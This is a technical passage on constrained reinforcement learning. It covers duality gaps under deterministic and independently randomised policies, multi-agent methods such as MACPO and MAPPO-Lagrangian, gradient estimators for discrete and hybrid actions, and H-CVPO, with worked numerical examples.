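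Agorio and colleagues prove that the team meets its requirements with probability 1 if every c_m is below 1, their sum is at most N − 1, and the errors from training, communication and the step size are small enough. They also assume that a robot can remain in any region indefinitely. Five robots could then cover each of six regions up to two thirds of the time. In that case, the total error must stay below about 0.14. The step size η contributes η/2 to this total, so η must be below about 0.27.

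*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) studies moving robots with unreliable radio links. Each possible link works with probability p at each step, and the network may never be fully connected at any one moment, so news that a region is occupied can arrive very late. Because the robots cannot store old messages forever, a contraction factor in the multiplier update makes past errors fade. This can leave a small violation of the requirements, which the designer can make as small as desired. In simulation, five robots patrolled six regions and met the requirements in every run.

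Agorio and colleagues rule out averaging as an alternative because it relies on convexity, which their assignment problem lacks. The next section explains how convexity is lost when separate agents choose independently.

### Adjusting a trained sequence model

A-Lag, the method proposed in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, also updates λ at deployment but never trains the policy on different values of λ. It starts with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that has learned to imitate a teacher's recorded attempts at many tasks. On a new task, the model adapts through the history in its input while its parameters stay fixed. An extra output predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action. For discrete actions, A-Lag changes each action's score ℓ(a) to

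ℓ(a) − λĉ(a)

and a softmax turns the new scores into probabilities. After each episode, λ moves in proportion to the episode's cost minus the budget, between zero and a preset maximum.

This reweighting gives a unique policy for every λ, so ties do not cause switching. If the original model chose the risky and safe actions equally often, λ ≈ 0.41 would produce the 40% policy, and the multiplier could stay there. A higher λ never raises the expected predicted cost in a given situation, but it can raise the actual cost of an episode, because different actions lead to different situations and the model predicts costs only one step ahead.

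DarkRoom is the only one of the five test environments with discrete actions. The agent searches a 13 × 13 grid for a hidden goal among 50 hidden obstacles, over 50 episodes of up to 30 steps each. Budgets range from 1 to 15. The table gives averages over three training seeds. Safe AD is a separately trained model without the cost output. The other three columns use the same trained A-Lag model.

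| | Safe AD | A-Lag, λ = 0 | A-Lag, λ = 0.3 | A-Lag, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| Cost per episode | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.47 | 3.45 |
| Episodes over budget | 22.9% | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| Average excess per episode | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

A fixed λ of 0.3, chosen beforehand on training tasks, achieves most of the reduction in cost. Adapting λ mainly reduces the size of the violations. A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. When 75% of a smaller set of recorded attempts came from the stronger of two teachers, A-Lag had a higher cost in DarkRoom than Safe AD (4.68 against 3.62). On Ant, a continuous task, adapting λ instead of setting it to 0 reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08.

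## Where duality fails: deterministic policies and independently chosen components

If the agent may use any randomised policy, the ties in the last section make the best policy hard to find, but it still exists and its return equals the optimal value of the dual problem. Designers often restrict the policy, for example by forbidding random choices or by having it choose each part of a large action independently. The duality gap can then be positive, and no value of the multiplier removes it.

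As the last section noted, every λ has at least one deterministic best response. Any class of policies that contains all the deterministic ones therefore has the same dual function as the class of all policies. In a finite problem, the lowest value of that function is the best reward any feasible policy can earn, so

duality gap = (best feasible reward over all policies) − (best feasible reward within the class).

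The gap is the reward lost to the restriction, and λ* is the same with or without it.

### Policies that never randomise

The example with a risky and a safe action has only two deterministic policies. Always taking the risky action has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.4, so the best feasible deterministic policy always takes the safe action and earns 0. The minimum of the dual function is still 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.4. As the limit rises, the best randomised reward rises with it, while the best deterministic reward stays at 0 until the limit reaches 1 and then jumps to 1. The proof of zero duality gap requires the best reward to be a concave function of the limit, and a function with such a jump is not concave.

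Designers still have good reasons to want deterministic policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) argues that they avoid behavior such as a self-driving car changing lanes at random, are easier to implement, and help multiple agents coordinate.

Finding the best one is much harder than finding the best randomised policy, which is the solution of a linear program. Suppose the maintenance crew can accept or decline one repair a week for three weeks, with a total budget of 10 and no discounting. Repair A is worth 70 and costs 6, while B and C are each worth 50 and cost 5. A crew that may randomise sorts the repairs by value per unit of cost. It always accepts A and accepts B with probability 0.8, which earns 110 at an expected cost of exactly 10. A crew that may not randomise has to compare combinations, and its best plan is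 B and C, which earns 100. This is the knapsack problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. (A later section returns to the gap that budgets create for whole-number choices.)

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this connection to prove that the problem is hard with a single state and two actions when the budget must hold at every moment of every run. If rewards and costs are fixed, a deterministic plan has the same total cost in every run, so the problem is just as hard when the limit applies to expected cost.

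With two limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. For example, the crew might have to assign each of twenty jobs to one of two teams, with each team limited to half of the total hours. Tossing a coin for each job meets both limits on average, but a deterministic policy meets them only if the jobs can be split into two groups with equal hours. Checking whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is also NP-hard.

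### Approximating the best deterministic policy

McMahan shows that near-optimal deterministic policies can nevertheless be computed when there is one constraint, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. According to the paper, whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

The algorithm exchanges the objective and the constraint. It looks for the lowest cost at which the crew can still earn a required value v, and then picks the largest v whose cost fits the budget. The required value becomes part of the state. In state s, the crew picks an action a and a required value v_{s′} for each possible next state, such that

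r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v_{s′} ≥ v.

Suppose the crew must still earn 100, its action earns 20 now, and a machine is equally likely to break or keep working. The algorithm could then require the crew to earn 70 more if the machine breaks and 90 more if it does not, since these average to the remaining 80. Among all such choices, the algorithm selects the one with the lowest cost.

The number of combinations of required values grows exponentially with the number of possible next states, and choosing among them is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm therefore sets the values one next state at a time and keeps a rounded running total. Rounding slightly reduces the reward but never causes the policy to exceed the budget, because the algorithm rounds only values, not costs.

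The result requires a process with finitely many states and actions and known probabilities. The main result covers a fixed number of steps, and an extension covers infinite discounted problems. The cost must be computable step by step and state by state, as expected cost, cost in every run and cost at every moment are. A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget does not qualify, and McMahan notes that such limits, like combinations of several limits, rule out approximation altogether. An algorithm that is polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions is also impractical for the crew's ten machines.

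The policy is also deterministic only in a weak sense. It may choose different actions in the same state, because the required value depends on what happened earlier. Policies that depend on the current state alone can be harder to optimise. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves that finding the lowest-cost policy of this kind, among those most likely to reach a target, is as hard as finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

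Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, find the same pattern for randomised policies when a limit applies to the expected remaining cost after every history. In their example, runs start in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The limit on the remaining cost is 1 after one start and 0 after the other. A policy without memory can never take that action, so it earns 0, while one that remembers the start earns γ/2. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds near-optimal policies with memory that exceed each limit only slightly.

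### When noise replaces the coin

Suppose the agent in the risky-and-safe example first sees a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that affects neither reward nor cost. It can take the risk whenever u is below 0.4. This policy is deterministic, since the same state always leads to the same action, but its expected reward and cost are both 0.4. The gap disappears because the randomness in the state replaces randomness in the policy.

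Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, use a general form of this idea. They assume that the process is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has a positive probability of being the first or the next. Random disturbances in physical systems usually have this property. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already shown that deterministic policies can then achieve every combination of expected reward and expected cost that randomised policies can.

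The occupancy-measure argument of Paternain and colleagues does not carry over directly to deterministic policies, because averaging the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives that of a randomised one. But duality only requires the achievable pairs (J_r, J_c) to form a convex set. In a non-atomic process, they form one even when only deterministic policies are allowed, and Rozada and colleagues use this to prove that the duality gap is zero.

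Non-atomicity is a condition on the states, so it fails whenever the crew records each machine's condition as one of five levels. Even when non-atomicity holds, the best deterministic policy may have to choose different actions in nearly identical states, as the rule for u does on either side of 0.4. A neural network may not learn such a rule.

Rozada and colleagues also propose a training method that changes the action in each state by

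π_new(s) = the action a that maximises A(s, a) − ‖a − π(s)‖² / (2η),

where A is the combined advantage, less a small penalty on large actions. A similar penalty keeps λ small. Their proof that the final policy converges assumes that the combined action value, after subtracting a quadratic term, is concave in the action. This makes sense for a robot's forces, but there is no action halfway between repairing a machine and replacing it. They demonstrate the method on robot navigation and fluid control, both with continuous actions.

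### Two components that choose independently

A product policy may randomise, but it draws each component of the action independently given the state. Suppose an agent acts once, choosing an action with two components, each 0 or 1. It receives a reward of 1 only if both components are 1, and it incurs a cost of 1 unless both are 0. Its expected cost may be at most d = 0.5. For example, the components could represent whether to upgrade each of two machines in a production line, where output improves only if both are upgraded, but upgrading one or both stops the line for a week.

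The agent incurs the cost whenever it earns a reward, so the expected reward of a feasible policy is at most 0.5. A joint policy reaches this bound by choosing (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise.

In a product policy, let p and q be the probabilities that each component is 1. The reward is pq, and the limit requires (1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. Using the whole budget gives

pq = 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1.5 − [(1 − p) + (1 − q)].

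When two numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are equal. The best choice is therefore 1 − p = 1 − q = √0.5, or p = q ≈ 0.293, which gives a reward of about 0.086.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both components always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both components always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each component 1 with probability 0.293, independently | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0), each half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

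The Lagrangian over product policies is

L(p, q, λ) = pq − λ(p + q − pq − 0.5).

With q fixed, it is a straight line in p, and the same is true the other way round, so its maximum lies at a corner where both probabilities are 0 or 1. The corner (1, 1) gives 1 − 0.5λ, (0, 0) gives 0.5λ, and the other two give −0.5λ. The dual function is therefore

D(λ) = max(1 − 0.5λ, 0.5λ),

with a minimum of 0.5 at λ = 1. The duality gap is 0.5 − 0.086 ≈ 0.414.

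As the number of components grows, the loss approaches the whole reward. If ten machines must all be upgraded to earn the reward and the other rules stay the same, a joint policy still earns 0.5. The best product policy upgrades each machine with probability 0.067 and earns about 2 × 10^−12.

Choosing components independently does no harm when they do not interact. If each machine wears separately, and reward and cost are sums over machines, the totals depend only on how often each machine is in each condition and receives each kind of work. A product policy can reproduce those frequencies for every machine. The gap appears when machines affect each other, for instance when one failure stops the whole line.

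### The quadratic condition on occupancy measures

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for teams of agents that all see the state and act independently. Mathematically, it makes no difference whether the components belong to separate agents or to one large action. For two components, a table of frequencies x comes from a product policy only if

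x(s, a_1, a_2) · x(s) = x(s, a_1) · x(s, a_2)

for every state and action. Here x(s) is the total frequency of state s, and x(s, a_1) is the frequency of choosing a_1 there, whatever the other component does. Dividing both sides by x(s)² gives the usual definition of independence.

This condition is quadratic in x, and the tables that satisfy it do not form a convex set. "Always (1, 1)" and "always (0, 0)" both satisfy it, but their average does not. The average has x(1, 1) = 0.5, while each component equals 1 with probability 0.5, so the condition requires x(1, 1) = 0.25. The last section mentioned this lack of convexity for robots that divide regions among themselves.

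Cost limits and the requirement that components be chosen independently are each manageable alone. Without cost limits, a deterministic policy is optimal, and every deterministic policy is a product policy when all components see the same state. With cost limits but no independence requirement, the problem is a linear program. When both apply, Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm. They prove that the duality gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy violates independence, and they construct an example with two agents and two safety requirements in which the gap is 3/4.

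### What primal-dual training does when there is a gap

Chen and colleagues analyse a primal-dual method that nearly solves the policy problem for each λ before updating λ. Compared with the best product policy, the average shortfall in reward disappears at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations. For one limit, their bound on the average excess cost has the form

λ_max × (average excess cost) ≤ (a term of order 1/√T) + 2Δ,

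where λ_max is the largest multiplier that the algorithm allows and Δ is the duality gap. They conclude that the method may converge to a policy that breaks the limit.

The term 2Δ is unnecessary, however, for an average over all iterations. Every policy in training nearly maximises the Lagrangian, and the dual function is the same as for joint policies, so the usual proof works with the best joint policy as the benchmark. In the two-component example, the method switches between (1, 1) and (0, 0), using each half the time, so the average reward and average cost are both 0.5. As with the greedy agent in the last section, the average is right, but neither policy is acceptable on its own.

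Smaller policy updates do not help. At the best product policy, with λ ≈ 0.414, neither component can increase the Lagrangian by changing only its own probability. But raising or lowering both probabilities together, along the line p = q, increases the Lagrangian, so gradient steps lead away from that policy.

In the terms of the earlier section on oscillation, friction is negative in this direction. Proportional control or a quadratic penalty can correct that. If training takes small steps directly on p and q, a gain K_P or a penalty strength β above about 1.41 stabilizes the best product policy, but that policy's reward is still only 0.086.

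Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, solve the dual problem because it is easier to distribute, accepting that the duality gap may be positive. Each agent keeps its own estimates of the multipliers and exchanges information with its neighbours until the estimates agree. They prove convergence to an equilibrium and analyse how far that equilibrium may be from feasible and from optimal. In the two-component example, the exact dual solution, λ = 1, does not lead to the 0.293 policy.

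### Training without a multiplier

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose has no multiplier. At each iteration, the algorithm checks the requirements in random order. If it finds one that the policy violates by more than a set tolerance, it improves the policy on that requirement alone, and otherwise it improves the reward. Component m updates its own probabilities by

π_m,new(a | s) ∝ π_m(a | s) exp(α Q_m(s, a)),

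where Q_m(s, a) is the value of choosing a when the other components follow their current policies.

In the two-component example, small updates of this kind bring both probabilities close to 0.293 from any starting values strictly between 0 and 1. A component gains more from choosing 1 when the other is likely to choose 1 too, which makes the lower probability rise faster while the policy is within its limit. When the policy is over the limit, the higher probability falls faster.

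In general, these separate updates introduce an error of their own. Let A_m be the advantage of component m's choice, averaged over the other components. The error depends on the advantage gap

ζ = the largest possible value of |A(s, a) − Σ_m A_m(s, a_m)|,

which is zero only if the joint action value is a sum of one term per component. For the reward in the two-component example, ζ = 1. If both components always choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, but switching together earns 1.

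With M components, the bound on both reward shortfall and excess cost is of order

√(M / (T(1 − γ)^5)) + ζ / (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the second term is 10,000ζ, but total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 when each step earns at most 1, so the bound is informative only when the components hardly interact. The bound also did not predict the good result in the two-component example.

Chen and colleagues show with two small examples that neither method is always better. In the example with a gap of 3/4, the best product policy has each agent choose its first action with probability 1/4. The primal-dual method produces only infeasible policies. The method without a multiplier gets within 14α of both probabilities if it starts in a suitable region and targets requirements slightly stricter than the real ones. With α = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after about 51,000 updates.

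In the other example, the primal-dual method finds the optimal policy in one iteration. If the two agents' starting probabilities p and q add up to 1, the method without a multiplier keeps their sum at 1. The safety score is then 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1 and always below the required level. Both examples are deliberately simple, so they show what can happen but not which method is more likely to work on a realistic task.

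### Closing the gap with a shared coin

If both components observe the same coin toss, they can choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Each then follows a fixed rule given the toss, and together they earn 0.5 on average at an average cost of 0.5. A random number already in the state works equally well if both components observe it.

An autoregressive policy gets the same result without a coin. It sets the first component to 1 with probability 0.5 and then copies that choice to the second. In general, any joint distribution satisfies

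π(a_1, a_2 | s) = π(a_1 | s) π(a_2 | s, a_1),

so a sufficiently flexible autoregressive policy can represent every joint policy, and the zero-gap theorem applies again. The next section covers how to train one.

Components that act repeatedly can also coordinate by switching actions on a shared clock. If both choose 1 in even weeks and 0 in odd weeks, their long-run average reward and cost are each 0.5. A shared multiplier that keeps changing at deployment can serve as the clock, as it does for the robots in the last section.

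### The strong-duality theorem for teams

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, state a theorem that appears to rule out the duality gap. They claim strong duality for teams with both shared and private observations, under policies in which the members randomise independently, "without any common randomness". They make the same claim in their earlier paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023).

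The two-component example is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the process moves to an end state after the single decision, with no further reward or cost, so that the team cannot take turns. The example then satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including strict feasibility, because always choosing (0, 0) has zero cost. But the best feasible reward is 0.086, while the dual value is 0.5.

The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of maximising and minimising. This requires both a convex set of policies and a Lagrangian with a suitable shape on that set, such as a linear one. Khan and Subramanian let each member draw a complete policy from its own distribution before the run starts. The Lagrangian is linear when one averages distributions over the team's policies. But averaging two distributions in which members choose independently generally gives one in which they do not,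 as "always (1, 1)" and "always (0, 0)" show, so the set is not convex. Averaging each member's probabilities separately keeps the set convex, but the reward pq is then no longer linear.

If the team may draw its policies jointly from any distribution over complete team policies, the set of these distributions is convex and the Lagrangian is linear in the distribution, so the rest of the argument still applies. In the two-component example, the shared coin toss is one such distribution.

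Khan and Subramanian support this correction in their later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), where they write that past results show strong duality requires joint randomisation in general. They prove that when each member draws a complete policy independently, the team can achieve no more than it could with independent random actions. Joint draws can achieve more, and it makes no difference whether the team draws from deterministic or randomised policies.

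When each member can receive only finitely many observations, they also show that joint draws are equivalent to having a coordinator, an imaginary agent that sees only the information all members share. At each step, the coordinator randomly draws a set of rules, one for each member, that determine how the members act on their private information. The 2023 paper also used a coordinator but did not let it randomise over these rules, so that coordinator could not produce joint draws.

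A team can work without an actual coordinator if its members agree on a random number before the run and each use it to select one deterministic policy from a shared list. They then need no communication beyond the observations they already have in common.

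## Policies over combined, sequential and mixed actions

An autoregressive policy can represent joint choices that independent components cannot, but it still has to learn them. With a continuous action, such as the force a robot arm applies, a critic can estimate how a slightly larger force would change reward and cost, and training can use that derivative to update the policy. A discrete action, such as whether a crew replaces a machine, has no such derivative. Training must instead apply the combined signal A_r − λA_c through the action probabilities or through a continuous approximation of the choice.

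### Three gradients for a discrete choice

The score-function gradient multiplies the signal by the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient of the Lagrangian is

∇_θ L = E[∇_θ ln π_θ(a | s) (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))],

averaged over the states and actions in the policy's occupancy measure. PPO-Lagrangian uses a version of this formula. The estimate is unbiased if the advantages are correct, and it needs only the actions that the agent actually took. Its weakness is variance.

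Suppose the crew replaces machine 3 with probability p = 0.1, and a sigmoid function turns a single score into p. If replacing the machine raises the penalised value by Δ, the true gradient for that score is p(1 − p)Δ = 0.09Δ. A week in which the crew replaces the machine gives an estimate of 0.81Δ, and any other week gives 0.01Δ. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.24Δ, so it takes 64 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.03Δ, a third of the true gradient. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2026) explains that the problem is worse for actions with thousands of components, because a single return has to be divided among components whose effects are hard to separate.

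If the critics can predict values for actions that the crew did not take, the algorithm can sum over all of them:

∇_θ L = E[Σ_a ∇_θ π_θ(a | s) (Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))].

In the example, this gives 0.09Δ every time. The only remaining variance is from sampling states, but any error in the critics now biases the gradient, including errors about actions the crew has never tried. The sum has four terms for one machine and 1,048,576 for ten. With a product policy, the algorithm can instead vary one machine's option at a time and keep the sampled decisions for the other nine. This takes 10 × 4 = 40 evaluations of each critic, but the other machines' sampled decisions add some variance.

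The third approach makes the choice itself continuous. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation adds random noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), with u_i uniform between 0 and 1, to the score ℓ_i of each option and computes

y_i = exp((ℓ_i + g_i)/T) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + g_j)/T).

The option with the highest ℓ_i + g_i is an exact draw from the softmax policy. At a positive temperature T, however, y is a blend such as 70% repair and 30% replace, so derivatives can pass through it:

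∇_θ L ≈ E[∇_θ (Q_r(s, y) − λQ_c(s, y))].

Each sample requires one evaluation of each critic and one differentiation. A lower T brings y closer to a real action and reduces the bias, but raises the variance, because the derivatives of y contain a factor of 1/T.

Blended actions never occur in the data, so the data don't determine the critics' values for them. Suppose y = 0 means doing nothing, which costs 0, and y = 1 means a repair, which costs 1. The cost critics y and y² are both correct for these two real actions, but at y = 0 the slope of y is 1 and the slope of y² is 0. The straight-through estimator, a common variant, evaluates the critics at the real action and uses the derivative of y only for the gradient, but that gradient still depends on the critics' undetermined slopes.

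### How a large multiplier amplifies errors

All three gradients multiply the cost critic's errors by λ. If the errors in A_r and A_c are independent and have standard deviations σ_r and σ_c, the error in the combined advantage has standard deviation

√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²).

With σ_r = σ_c = 5, the noise is about 7 at λ = 1 and 50 at λ = 10. If two repairs have the same cost but their reward advantages differ by 20, the difference is easy to detect at λ = 1 but too small to distinguish from the noise at λ = 10. To reduce the error to 5, the crew would have to average 2 samples at λ = 1 and about 100 at λ = 10.

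Dividing the advantage by 1 + λ does not help, since it shrinks the signal and the noise equally. The problem is worst near the optimal multiplier, where the actions that the best policy mixes have almost equal penalised values. Their differences in reward and cost nearly cancel, but the errors do not. The effect of a high λ depends on how λσ_c compares with σ_r, not on λ alone, because recording costs in larger units raises λ and lowers σ_c by the same factor.

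More samples remove only random errors. If the critic overestimates the cost advantage of a replacement by 0.5, the combined advantage at λ = 10 is 5 too low, no matter how many weeks of data the crew records.

### Product, autoregressive and hybrid policies

The choice of policy determines which joint actions training can find and how much computation each decision requires. In the table, k denotes a discrete mode and x its continuous settings.

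| Policy | Probability of an action | What it can represent | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | π_1(a_1 \| s) × … × π_M(a_M \| s) | Any probabilities for each component, but no coordination beyond the state | 40 scores for the ten machines, all at once |
| Autoregressive | π(a_1 \| s) π(a_2 \| s, a_1) … | Every joint distribution, if the network is flexible enough | 40 scores for the ten machines, in ten successive steps |
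| Hybrid | π(k \| s) π(x \| s, k) | Settings that depend on the mode | One score and one set of settings per mode |

A product policy needs the least computation, but it can leave a duality gap. An autoregressive policy avoids the gap but needs more computation. For the ten machines, it has to handle 1 + 4 + … + 4^9 = 349,525 possible sequences of earlier choices, so a network must share its parameters among them. Drawing an action takes ten steps, but when the algorithm trains on a recorded action, a transformer can compute all ten probabilities in one pass, as language models do with tokens.

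The two-component example from the last section shows what training does. Let p be the probability that the first component is 1, and q_1 and q_0 the probabilities that the second is 1 after a first choice of 1 or 0. The Lagrangian is

L = p q_1 − λ(p + (1 − p)q_0 − 0.5).

For λ > 0 and p strictly between 0 and 1, raising q_1 always increases L and raising q_0 always lowers it, so the second component learns to copy the first. L then reduces to (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ, which is the Lagrangian of the risky-and-safe example with a limit of 0.5. There is no longer a duality gap, but the first component's two actions still tie at λ = 1 and p can oscillate, so an autoregressive policy also needs one of the earlier remedies, such as proportional control or an entropy bonus.

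In a hybrid action, the settings usually have to depend on the mode. A car that switches between electric and engine-assisted driving needs a different power setting for each, and a policy that drew mode and power independently would often choose a power setting that doesn't suit the mode. When there are few modes, the policy can have a separate output for each. Ten generators that can each be on or off have 1,024 modes, so an autoregressive policy that sets the ten switches one at a time would be more practical. For large discrete sets, *CHDP* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned codebook to map the discrete actions into a low-dimensional space. It reports success rates up to 19.3% above the previous best method on hybrid-action benchmarks.

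Grid-like actions such as stock orders allow a shortcut that needs less computation. In the method of Akkerman and colleagues, the network outputs a continuous vector, which the algorithm rounds to the nearest grid point. The algorithm then tries neighbours that differ in a single entry and uses the critic to guide a search towards better ones. With N entries and up to d steps in either direction, there are 2Nd neighbours to check, or 100 for ten products and five steps. Standard methods for continuous actions can train the network on its output before rounding, so the gradient never has to pass through the rounding. The method has no cost limit, though the search could rank neighbours by Q_r − λQ_c. This would help only if neighbouring actions also had similar costs, and a fixed charge for placing any order would make the costs of some neighbours differ sharply.

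Policies over hybrid actions can also be trained with two kinds of gradient at once. Alvo and colleagues have a network propose continuous settings for every mode, then sample a mode and apply its settings. The score-function gradient trains the choice of mode, and derivatives through a simulator train the settings. A further term accounts for the effect of current settings on later choices of mode. Omitting it would bias the gradient, though it becomes negligible once the choice of mode is nearly optimal. In tests on stock ordering and on a control system with switching modes, the method outperformed PPO, and its advantage grew with the number of continuous settings.

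The method needs a simulator that is smooth in the settings and can replay the same random events under different policies. It was tested without a cost limit. For a fixed λ, the same approach would apply to r − λc if the cost changes smoothly. A cost of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so derivatives through the simulator would miss most of the constraint.

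### Components trained as separate agents

A product policy can treat each component as an agent with its own network, and methods for constrained teams then apply. The best known are multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, introduced together. Both rely on an identity that splits the joint advantage among agents who choose in sequence:

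A(s, a_1, …, a_M) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_M(s, a_1, …, a_M).

Each term is the gain from one agent's choice, given the choices of the agents before it and averaged over those after it. Suppose both components in the last section's example choose 1 with probability 0.293, so the expected reward is 0.086. Once the first component chooses 1, the expected reward rises by 0.207, to 0.293, and once the second does too, it rises by 0.707, to 1. The gains sum to the joint advantage, 0.914. If we instead average each gain over the other component's choices, both are 0.207, and their sum is less than half of the joint advantage. The difference is the advantage gap ζ from the last section, and conditioning in sequence eliminates it. The identity also holds for costs, and therefore for A_r − λA_c.

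In MACPO, the agents update their policies one after another. Each maximises its own term given the new policies of the agents before it, while keeping its predicted costs within their limits and its policy close to the old one. Gu and colleagues prove that if the starting policy meets the cost limits, every later policy in training does too, and the reward never falls.

The proof requires very small steps because it subtracts a penalty of 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any state. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396, while the discounted sum of advantages can never exceed 100. Measuring the divergence in every state is also impractical with neural networks, so researchers approximate it in practice, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

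MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained step with a PPO update on the combined advantage, and gives each agent a multiplier for each of its own limits. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it is easier to implement than MACPO and usually takes less computing time, but cannot guarantee that the limits hold. The review also says that the method's adaptive multipliers are not sensitive to their starting values. This is doubtful, since the adaptive multipliers of Achiam and colleagues still sometimes performed badly when their starting values were high.

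Both methods have two limitations for structured actions. Each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action, so neither method can include a cost for having more than three machines out of service at once. Updating in sequence changes how the agents learn but not which policies they can represent, so both components in the example can still get stuck at 0. Gu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots with continuous actions and report that both consistently met the cost limits, with rewards comparable to those of other methods.

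When agents share a cost, penalizing them equally can stop them from learning. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward, but an equal penalty discourages all three and they get stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead divides each increase in cost according to how strongly each robot's action affects the safety margin. If the cost rises by 2 and the robots account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the influence, they are assigned costs of 4.2, 1.2 and 0.6, which average 2. The multiplier still responds to the undivided cost. In the load-carrying task, the robots finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as with constrained baselines.

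The shares come from derivatives through the robots' dynamics, which discrete actions do not have. Zheng and colleagues mention an older method for rewards, COMA, that avoids derivatives by comparing an agent's action with its own alternatives while the other actions stay fixed. For costs, this comparison is

Q_c(s, a) − Σ_{a′} π_m(a′ | s) Q_c(s, a′, a_{−m}),

where a_{−m} stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose the crew pays 1 in any week when more than three machines are out of service, and this week four are. If the policy would have kept a given one of the four running half the time, that machine's cost advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the six running machines it is zero, because no change to any one of them would have avoided the cost.

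### Reweighting hybrid actions with H-CVPO

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) presents H-CVPO, which extends an earlier method for continuous actions. H-CVPO first calculates better probabilities for the hybrid actions and then fits the policy to them, which avoids differentiating through the choice of mode. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, so its results still need independent confirmation.

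The first step looks for a target distribution q over modes and settings. With the current policy π_i and both critics fixed, it solves

maximise E_q[Q_r(s, k, x)]

subject to E_q[Q_c(s, k, x)] ≤ h and average KL(q, π_i) ≤ δ.

Here h is a threshold for the predicted cost. Since q can be any joint distribution, the duality gap is zero under strict feasibility. The solution is

q(k, x | s) = π_i(k, x | s) exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η) / Z(s),

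where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and η is the multiplier for the KL limit, not a step size as before. The algorithm finds λ and η by minimising a convex function of these two variables, so λ is not a running total of past violations.

Suppose a hybrid car uses its engine-assisted mode 60% of the time, with Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 4, and its electric mode 40% of the time, with Q_r = 8 and Q_c = 1. With η = 2, the update lowers the electric mode's share to 20% if λ = 0 and raises it to 52% if λ = 1. Errors in the cost critic also enter the exponent. At λ = 10 and η = 5, overestimating an action's cost by 0.5 divides its weight by about 2.7, although the KL limit restricts how far the whole target can move.

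In practice, the algorithm draws several settings for each mode from the current policy and scores them all. It therefore sums over the discrete choices and samples only the continuous ones. This is feasible with the 3 to 16 modes in the experiments, but not with millions.

The second step fits the policy to the target by maximising E_q[ln π(k | s) + ln π(x | s, k)]. The KL divergence also splits into one part for the modes and one for the settings given the mode. H-CVPO limits each part separately, so a large change in the settings does not reduce how far the modes can change, or vice versa. If the fitted policy breaks either limit, the algorithm restores the old policy.

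Before the fit, the algorithm checks whether the target exceeds the cost threshold or the KL limit, which can happen because the search for λ and η covers only a bounded range and relies on a sample of states. If the excess is above a set tolerance, the algorithm skips the update.

None of this guarantees that the policy meets d. The threshold h applies to predicted costs in stored states, not to the cost of a whole run. Yan proves that the next policy stays feasible if the current one has enough room below the limit, but the required margin depends on the largest policy change in any state, while the KL limits restrict only the average change.

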